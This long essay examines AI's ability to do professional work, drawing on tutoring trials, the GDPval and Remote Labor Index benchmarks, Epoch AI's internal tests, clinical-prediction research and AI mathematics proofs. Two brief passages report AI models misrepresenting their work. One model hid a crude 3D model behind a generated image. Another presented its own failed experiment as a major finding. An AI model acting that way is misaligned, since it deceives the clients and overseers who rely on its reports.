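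Aila can draft a whole lesson. In a ten-week trial with 464 primary teachers in autumn 2025, teachers using Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning, compared with three hours and 19 minutes for the others. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that teachers used Aila less as the weeks went on, and that some preferred to adapt lessons they already had. Neither trial measured what pupils learned.

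A third trial did, and its results were worse. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes an experiment with 193 teachers and over 2,800 students at a chain of Turkish private schools. For ten weeks, some of the teachers had an AI assistant, which they used mainly to write notes, assignments and exams. Their students found lessons less enjoyable and less interesting. Exam results didn't change on average, but they fell among students whose teachers had weaker results before the trial. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that weaker teachers used the AI's material without revising it, though nobody observed the lessons to check.

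Only one experiment seems to have compared lessons written entirely by AI with lessons written by teachers, and it was too small to show that the AI's lessons were as effective. The two groups' final test scores did not differ significantly, which *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) cites as showing that ChatGPT's plans were "at least as effective". But the published statistics imply that only about 40 students took part, and an experiment of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, three times the average effect of human tutoring.

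AI-written tests and exercises need checking. In *StudentBench*, students disputed the answers to about 11% of the maths practice problems from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate for any model, though some of the students were probably wrong. Expert tutors ranked the models' problems and lesson plans only against those of other models, so the rankings don't show how they compare with teachers' work.

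No published study seems to have compared how much students learn from a whole AI-written curriculum with how much they learn from a human-written one. Such a study would be practical. The Khanmigo trial estimated its yearly effect with a standard error of 0.035 SD, and a similarly precise trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 SD (2.8 standard errors) between two curricula. AI clearly helps teachers plan faster, but the claim that it plans better than they do is untested.

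### Running a class

Teachers also have to persuade children to try, earn enough trust that pupils will admit when they are confused, and keep order. If learning depends heavily on this part of the job, AI tutors should do well with people who already want to learn and badly with everyone else, which mostly matches the trial results.

*StudentBench* used paid volunteers and excluded sessions in which people made little effort or kept switching browser tabs. The Harvard students had chosen a demanding course. In the LearnLM trial, the platform opened a chat whenever a pupil in the tutoring group made a mistake, so nobody had to ask for help.

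Children often don't use an AI tutor when they have to start the conversation themselves. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports a study in which 40–47% of students working independently never used the AI. Such non-use was less likely to be hidden in the Khanmigo trial's results, because its researchers kept pupils in the results even after they left remedial lessons, as 40% of the sample had by the last term. Pupils in one group were also no more likely to be missing test scores than those in the other.

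Having an adult present isn't enough alone to solve the problem. A teacher or specialist led the Khanmigo sessions, but pupils still rarely asked the AI for help. When Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, the number of messages didn't noticeably change. In a study of an AI reading tutor, human helpers got children to use it more, but the children's reading didn't improve. One of the researchers told Chalkbeat that the children never used it enough to show whether it worked (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026).

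Better design might help. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that speaks to pupils through a cartoon of their own teacher, who chooses the problems. Half of the 6,000 pupils who had access solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The comparison was not randomised, so the pupils who used it more may have been keener. Rori's much larger gain in Ghana came from two sessions a week in school. Oreopoulos and Low note that software tends to help most where the usual teaching is weak.

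Pupils' trust in an AI tutor is harder to assess. Oreopoulos and Low note that the LearnLM trial presented the AI tutor to pupils as human, so its results don't show how pupils would respond to a tutor they knew was a machine. The human tutors who checked the AI's messages made 44% of their edits to change the pace, often because a pupil was getting frustrated with yet another question. Another 20% changed the tone, for instance to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before. A newer model with a memory of past lessons could probably make some of these changes itself.

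In all of these trials, teachers or other staff ran the class, setting the timetable, dealing with behaviour and taking responsibility for the pupils' safety. On present evidence, running a class is still a human job, and an AI tutor's results depend partly on how well someone does it.

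## Does beating professionals on tasks mean being able to do their jobs?

On office tasks that come with full instructions, professionals now usually rate AI's work at least as highly as their peers'. But on complete freelance projects, the best system tested by mid-2026 matched the paid professional only about one time in six. Jobs also include work that neither kind of test covers, such as finding out what a client needs and taking responsibility for mistakes.

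### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to compare AI with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might be to write a care plan, a spreadsheet or a legal brief, and it comes with any files needed. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

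In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The company has since built a second, internal version with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on this version, but without the predecessor's score, this gain doesn't show how the model compares with professionals.

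A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A model could score 83% by winning on slightly better presentation, even if it got a drug dose wrong in every comparison it lost. The experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on whole projects from the freelance market. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it includes 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours, an average of at least 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

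When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That was nearly double Claude Opus 4.8's rate, and stronger models have come out since. Fable 5's failures were often close to professional work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier models' but had crudely rounded prongs.

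The same model can score very differently on the two tests. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval but on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of this gap. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, slides or spreadsheets, which language models produce well. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require an agent to operate specialised software for 3D modelling, video or sound and judge the result by eye or ear. These projects also tend to be longer, and one serious fault can make a client reject all the work.

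GDPval is therefore closer to the work of lawyers and financial analysts, and the Remote Labor Index is closer to the work of designers and animators. The index's 15.8% automation rate doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8% of a lawyer's job.

The freelance results also cast doubt on using METR's time horizons to forecast progress in every profession. In software, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across its projects. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

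Its researchers also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. They adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of older models' projects, in line with the human evaluators. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator to hide the crudeness of its 3D model of a bathroom. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated marking of complicated work may be more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether a model has reached a professional standard.

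### When the model has to find the facts

GDPval's instructions contain every detail the model needs. The research firm SemiAnalysis criticises this in its presentation of GDPx, a test it released in November 2026. In GDPx's finance section, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that the best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity and biology, so the overall figure may understate their ability in those fields.

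In Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase benchmark, the facts needed for the tasks are spread across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 came first but met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. A busy manager is less likely to notice these subtler omissions.

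Models score much higher when they get credit for partly finished work. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test with 200 tasks, each of which would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. Experts from 83 occupations helped create the tasks. In one, the agent compares the plans of a five-storey building with drawings of its sides and interior, then reports where the doors and windows don't match. Claude Fable 5.2 met 56.6% of the harder requirements, and Gemini 4 Carbon met 54.3% at less than a sixth of the cost.

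None of these scores measures the gap between AI and people, because a professional given eight hours and 2,000 unfamiliar files would miss things too.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between doing tasks and doing a job by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

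*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the full standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that has to check itself.

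Hong and colleagues give an example from October. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their response length too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. An employer who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

This is some of the most realistic evidence available, but it comes from a few tasks at one small organisation, which also marked them. The models got no feedback, although human employees often hand in drafts that need revision. Epoch AI also removed simple chart-making from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. So the finding that no model passed any task is partly a result of which tasks were left. If the two rounds are comparable, the best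 Claude score rose by 17 points in about a month.

### How small errors add up

A model can be very reliable at each step of a job and still often fail at the whole. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each depending on the one before, and the model gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing the job correctly is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So about one job in three goes wrong. Now suppose someone or something checks each step, catches a share c of the errors and has the model try again once. If the second attempt also succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of getting a step right becomes

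0.98 + (0.02 × c × 0.98)

The table shows what this does to the whole job, assuming that the check never rejects correct work.

| Checking | Chance of completing all 20 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| After each step, catching half of errors | 81% |
| After each step, catching 90% of errors | 95% |
| After each step, catching every error | 99% |
| Only at the end, catching 90% of failed jobs and starting again once | 87% |

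If a model has a 2% chance of making an error at each of 20 steps, it has about a 67% chance of finishing without one. Catching and correcting half of the errors would raise its chance of success to about 82%, which is about as much as halving the error rate would. People make mistakes too, and they complete long projects largely because they notice and correct them. Models are often poor at this, as the engineering tests in *EngiWorld* showed.

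Retrying also helps much less if the model repeats its mistake. If the check catches 90% of errors but only half of the second attempts succeed, the figure falls from 95% to 80%. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* gives examples of both random and repeated errors from ShellBench, a benchmark of personal errands. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, so a retry might well have fixed some of its failures. But in 79.5% of attempts at one task, agents forgot that someone had to collect a child from school, and a retry would probably have failed in the same way.

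A separate checker can reduce this problem. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. This improved the results, though the best automation rate was still only 15.8%.

### What a job includes besides tasks

Every benchmark sets tasks that somebody has already decided need doing. A shop owner may ask an accountant for help with a tax return when the real problem is that the shop will run out of cash by spring. A good accountant notices this and raises it. Barton says Mercor's test left out three parts of accounting: asking the right questions, talking to clients and building up unwritten knowledge.

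AI can do some of the work in professional jobs. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Its search for a problem worth solving was impressive, but the business plan still has to attract paying customers. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 is close to expert level on most intellectual computer tasks, but points out that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

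Missing context may be easier to fix. An experienced employee knows why the firm dropped a supplier, or which client reads only the first page of a report. Much of this was never written down, so a model can't find it by searching the files. A model used at the firm for a year, with access to its emails and meetings, might learn much of it. Tests that use a fresh copy of the model for each task can't measure how much it would learn this way.

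Accountability depends on law and contracts as well as ability. A client can sue a negligent lawyer or engineer. A program has no licence to lose, but its seller could promise compensation and buy insurance. Better performance would make that insurance cheaper, but someone would still have to agree to compensate clients.

Clients also have to trust a professional enough to tell the truth, and machines may sometimes have an advantage here. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had 239 people talk about their health with an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than those who believed a person did. But people who confide in a machine may not be willing to follow its advice, for instance to accept a painful treatment.

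### Redesigning the job

Defenders of the forecast can reply that a machine needn't do a job in its present form. The Latent Damage System couldn't hold a conversation with a worried client, but it could take the client's adviser through a series of basic questions. Firms can put their files in order, use standard forms and send unusual cases to a person. Barton compares this with cars, which are valuable because they can go 60 miles an hour, a speed nobody expects people to run at.

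This reply is strong for routine work with clear results, such as a simple tax return, but weaker when the unusual cases are hard to recognise. A medical service that sends complicated patients to a doctor has to identify them first, and a patient who leaves out an important symptom may look like a simple case.

The work left to humans also limits the gain in productivity. If AI took over 32 of the 40 hours a lawyer spends on a case, the lawyer could handle five times as many cases. If checking the AI's work added eight hours per case, the lawyer could handle only two and a half times as many. That would still transform the profession, but it would not show that AI could do the lawyer's whole job.

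Redesigning professional work could fulfil the Susskinds' prediction that its twentieth-century form will end. It would be weaker evidence that machines had met the LEAP definition of AGI, which covers desk tasks as people did them in 2025.

### Human-AI teams and loss of skill

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, these teams did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They tended to beat the stronger partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

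Doctors using GPT-4 diagnosed less accurately than GPT-4 alone, probably because people aren't good enough at knowing when to overrule the machine. Overruling it raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree.

People also accept bad advice from AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their work about 40% higher. On a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

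Most of these experiments used older systems and gave people little practice with them. Better training could help, and so could software that shows how likely each answer is to be wrong. But a person's contribution usually shrinks as the machine improves. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person and a program together could beat a program alone. Today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds little.

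Using AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

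Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some of 52 programmers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The Turkish pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot had a similar problem once they lost access to it. The quiz came straight after the programming, though, so it can't show whether the gap would last through months of real work.

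Loss of skill could make machines seem to overtake professionals sooner by making the professionals worse. The LEAP definition's fixed baseline avoids this.

### Licensing, liability and cost

Even if a system could do a whole job, it might be years before the law allowed it to. American courts generally let only licensed lawyers represent other people. Governments can loosen such rules in stages, as Utah is doing with prescriptions, but each stage takes time.

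Companies must also consider who pays for errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The compensation was only a few hundred dollars, but a hospital or an engineering firm that used AI unsupervised could face claims for millions.

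Cost can delay adoption even when a model is often successful. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each one. Suppose an attempt costs $100, checking it costs $50, and the client hires a freelancer for $600 if it fails. With a success rate of 15.8%, the average cost is

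$150 + (0.842 × $600) ≈ $655

That is more than the cost of hiring the freelancer straight away. The client saves money only when the AI succeeds more than 25% of the time, and at 50% the average cost is $450. Adoption could therefore stay low while a model improves steadily, then rise quickly once its success rate passes the break-even point.

People also adopt the same technology at very different speeds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The models may work less well in some languages, but income, internet access and local rules must explain much of the difference. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks ability, just as the fact that radiologists still have jobs doesn't show that computers read scans badly.

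Low adoption is more informative where these barriers are weak. Epoch AI needs no licence to let a model write its reports, and doing so would save a lot of staff time. Of the tasks it has tested, making simple charts is the only one it says it has partly automated so far.

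## How can a machine match an expert without thinking like one?

Clients mostly judge professional work by its results, and a human expert's method is rarely the only way to get good results. Richard and Daniel Susskind use the term "AI fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think.

### The argument the Susskinds reject

People who wanted to automate expert work in the 1980s usually began by interviewing an expert, as Richard Susskind did for the Latent Damage System. But experts can't explain much of what they do. "We can know more than we can tell," the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966. His examples included driving, which nobody masters by studying the theory of the motor car. The economist David Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). It seemed to protect a lot of skilled work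 from machines:

1. A machine can do a task only if a programmer writes down the steps that a person follows.
2. For much skilled work, such as diagnosis, people can't state those steps.
3. So machines can't do that work.

In 2003 Autor and two colleagues argued that computers could not readily drive, write legal documents or diagnose illness. Daniel Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, describes how quickly such judgements went out of date. A basic driverless car appeared within two years. In 2015 Autor gave another example, recognising a bird from a brief glimpse, and an app that could do it came out the same year.

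The Susskinds think a program can match an expert without following a person's steps. HR Magazine reports that one of AI's founders told them "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us". In his January 2026 lecture, Daniel Susskind calls researchers who copied human anatomy, reasoning or rules "purists", and those who cared only about how well the machine performed "pragmatists". He dates the pragmatists' victory to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov could not have put his intuition into rules, but IBM didn't need him to. By Susskind's figures, Deep Blue calculated 330 million moves a second, while Kasparov could consider at most 110 in a turn.

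Even Deep Blue contained a fair amount of human judgement, because grandmasters helped its designers decide what makes a chess position good. Today's neural networks descend from simplified models of nerve cells, so they are closer to the purists' approach of copying humans.

Autor later offered another explanation of why machines could do these tasks. He suggested that programs that learn from examples work out the unwritten rules people follow without knowing it. Susskind replies that the program's rules may be nothing like the expert's. His example of the Stanford skin cancer program shows only that this is possible, because a program could match dermatologists' accuracy by using some of the same signs. The Go program AlphaGo is better evidence. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol after placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players had long considered a terrible move.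 AlphaGo had learned partly from 30 million moves by human experts, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from three days of games against itself.

The Susskinds' argument removes one reason for thinking that machines can't do expert work, but only evidence about a particular task can show whether a machine can do it.

### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists had evidence against the AI fallacy decades before Deep Blue. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

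One of the formulas was little more than a tally. In a 1928 study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois, a sociologist listed 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

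A 1941 study found a much larger gap. Its scale added up 30 ratings of patients with schizophrenia to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%, based on averaging the figures Grove and Meehl give for each outcome.

Grove, Zald and colleagues later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as that between 60% and 50% accuracy. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate, although the clinicians had more information in most of the studies. The clinicians' experience made little difference to the results. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical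 Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health predictions, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

That is a modest advantage, and nearly half of the studies had no clear winner. But even a draw supports the Susskinds, because it means a formula with no clinical reasoning did as well as a trained clinician.

An invented example shows how little such a formula needs to contain. Suppose a clinic's records show that people with a sore throat and no other symptoms have odds of 1 to 8 of a bacterial infection. Fever doubles the odds, swollen glands double them again, and pus on the tonsils multiplies them by four. Let F, G and P each be 1 if the patient has that symptom and 0 if not. Then

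S = F + G + 2P

odds of infection = 2^S / 8

A patient with fever and pus scores 3, so the odds are 8/8, a 50% chance. A patient with all three symptoms scores 4 and has a 67% chance, and one with none has an 11% chance.

The formula contains no physiology, and it would give the same answers if the symptoms were labelled A, B and C. It could still beat a doctor who gives fever too much weight, or who judges the same symptoms differently at the end of a long shift. But it can't account for a patient's struggle to breathe, which isn't one of its three symptoms. Someone also has to look down the patient's throat. In the 1941 study, many of the 30 ratings were psychiatrists' impressions. The formulas in these studies combined observations better than people did, but they often relied on people to make those observations.

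### Three routes to expert results

Modern systems use far more information than three symptoms. They reach expert level mainly by learning from experts' work, practising on problems with checkable answers, and searching huge numbers of possibilities. The strongest systems combine all three.

A program can learn from experts' answers, such as past diagnoses, translations or Go moves, without being given their reasons. Language models learn this way on a vast scale during pretraining, although their training text also includes many of the experts' explanations.

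Such a program can become better than the people it learned from, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose five doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

If five doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority's answer will be right about 94% of the time. A program that learned to predict the majority's answer perfectly would therefore beat all five. But shared mistakes don't cancel out. If most doctors miss a certain kind of heart attack in women, the program will learn to miss it too, unless its training data includes what later tests found.

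Reinforcement learning can work without experts' answers, because it strengthens whatever method scores well, including methods no person would use. Google DeepMind's 2024 system AlphaProof trained on about a million mathematics problems that another network had translated into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took three days to solve its three problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

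This kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because a grader that marks answers only right or wrong gives it nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will produce about five successes to learn from in 500 attempts.

Search means generating many candidates and keeping the best. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means considering 35⁶ sequences, or about 1.8 billion. A computer that considers 330 million a second can do this in less than six seconds. Looking eight moves ahead would take it almost two hours, so chess programs also need ways to skip unpromising lines.

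Language models extend search to problems where nobody can list the options in advance. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that when researchers tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematics problems, it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians said a specialist might have found any one of these results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work in many areas of mathematics.

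### Which fields have cheap checks

Reinforcement learning and search both need a quick and cheap way to tell good answers from bad ones. The professions differ greatly in this.

| Work | How people find out whether it is right | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Software checks every step | Seconds to hours |
| Programming | Automatic tests, which miss some faults | Seconds to hours |
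| Bookkeeping | Totals that have to agree | Minutes |
| Engineering design | Simulations, then physical tests | Hours to months |
| Diagnosis | Later medical tests | Days to months |
| Forecasting and investing | Events | Days to years |
| Teaching | Students' later work without help | Weeks to years |
| Drafting contracts | A dispute, if there is one | Years |
| Choosing what a school should teach | No agreed check | – |

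A checker also has to be very accurate if most of the candidates are bad. If a model writes 1,000 arguments and only one is sound, a checker that accepts the sound one and wrongly accepts 1% of the others will pass about eleven arguments, ten of them bad. The AI grader for *Legal Research Bench* was much less accurate than that.

Without a good check, developers have to rely more on experts' past work. Models built this way can still perform well, as the results on diagnosis and short legal questions show. But the approach is probably better suited to matching a good professional than to far surpassing the best ones.

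### Dreyfus on embodied skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed with Polanyi that experts can't state their rules, but he went further. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, he argued that experts mostly don't follow rules at all. A learner driver remembers instructions about when to change gear, while an experienced driver simply responds to the road.

Dreyfus thought people could pick out the relevant facts because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, so some things strike them as important before they start to reason. A computer has only the facts someone gives it. A programmer could add a rule for picking out the relevant ones, but the computer would then need another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end.

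This was a powerful criticism of the AI of the time, which relied on written rules. Programs that learn from examples avoid the endless series of rules, because training adjusts them to respond to whatever mattered in past cases. But people often still decide what information a program gets. In the emergency-room study, doctors and nurses had already examined the patients and written down what seemed important. The optimiser that left no room for a spanner had no information about the need for one.

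Some of the older evidence counts against Dreyfus, though. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study in which counsellors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing each student and seeing their personality scores and an eight-page personal record. A formula that used only an aptitude test and high-school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

Dreyfus's objection is therefore strongest for work that requires responding to people or objects from moment to moment, such as surgery, calming a classroom or cross-examining a witness. It is much weaker for predictions based on facts already recorded.

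### Felin and Holweg on new theories

Felin and Holweg object in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories that go beyond the data and then test them by experiment. They imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Nearly all the astronomy in its training data would put the Earth at the centre of the universe, often with careful calculations. They argue that the model would therefore call Galileo deluded, and would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer.

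The main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird over 50 pounds could fly and concluded that people couldn't either. Leading physicists and astronomers agreed that human flight was impossible. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, Samuel Langley's attempt failed in front of a crowd, and *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Anyone who simply matched their beliefs to the evidence would have given up. The Wrights had a theory that divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what to test.

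Felin and Holweg admit they chose a case in which the unlikely belief proved right. Most people who defy the evidence are wrong, and many failed inventors were probably just as confident as the Wrights. The Wrights also tested extensively, including in their own wind tunnel, and a machine that could propose and test many theories might not need the Wrights' stubbornness. Felin and Holweg were describing the AI of about 2024, and they accept that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they consider human.

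### What the proofs of 2026 show

Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model was "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems" is now clearly false in mathematics.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had considered the problem hard for eight decades, and the solution used tools from a distant field. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted it for a leading journal "without any hesitation", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In September, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof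 he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

A smaller result is even closer to the Galileo example. Physics World reports that mathematicians had worked for 60 years on another Erdős problem, starting from his probabilistic approach. A language model took a different approach and found a proof less than a page long. The usual approach must have been far more common in its training data, so the model wasn't just repeating the majority view.

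It is less clear whether AI can build theories. Many mathematicians had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need new theories. In March 2026 Terence Tao said it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

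If the Riemann proof contains a new theory, Felin and Holweg's objection fails for mathematics. If it contains only known methods, the mathematicians who expected a new theory, much like the economists, wrongly assumed that a machine would need what a person would need.

People still contributed much of the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Earlier in the year, Claude had tried more than 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis without success, but it made progress on a related problem. The mathematician Youness Lamzouri then confirmed that progress with a more intuitive argument and went further, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. Human understanding can evidently still produce results that the machine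 missed.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about fields without a proof checker. Lean rejects flawed proofs, so a model can write thousands of them and waste only computing power, but a hospital that tried thousands of flawed treatments would harm patients. Lean also confirms only that the code proves a given statement, so a person has to make sure it is the right statement. This is fairly easy for a famous conjecture, but when a couple wants a fair divorce settlement, deciding what "fair" means may be most of the lawyer's work.

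Science falls somewhere in between. A wind tunnel can test a theory of flight, but much more slowly than Lean checks a proof. AI may therefore be able to develop and test scientific theories, but only as fast as someone can run the experiments.

### Abbate's criticism

In his 2025 book *How to Think About AI*, Richard Susskind also treats Deep Blue's victory as a turning point, according to *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age* (Gibb, 2025). Janet Abbate, a historian of computing, reviewed the book in *Metascience* and concluded that it is "full of contradictions", as quoted in *Abbate on Susskind on AI* (Naughton, 2026). She finds Susskind both distrustful and admiring of the technology industry, and aware of AI's faults but uncritical of the promise that it will save humanity. She also complains that he leaves "little room for human agency", because he never asks readers to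 imagine AI designed differently or controlled by anyone but giant companies.

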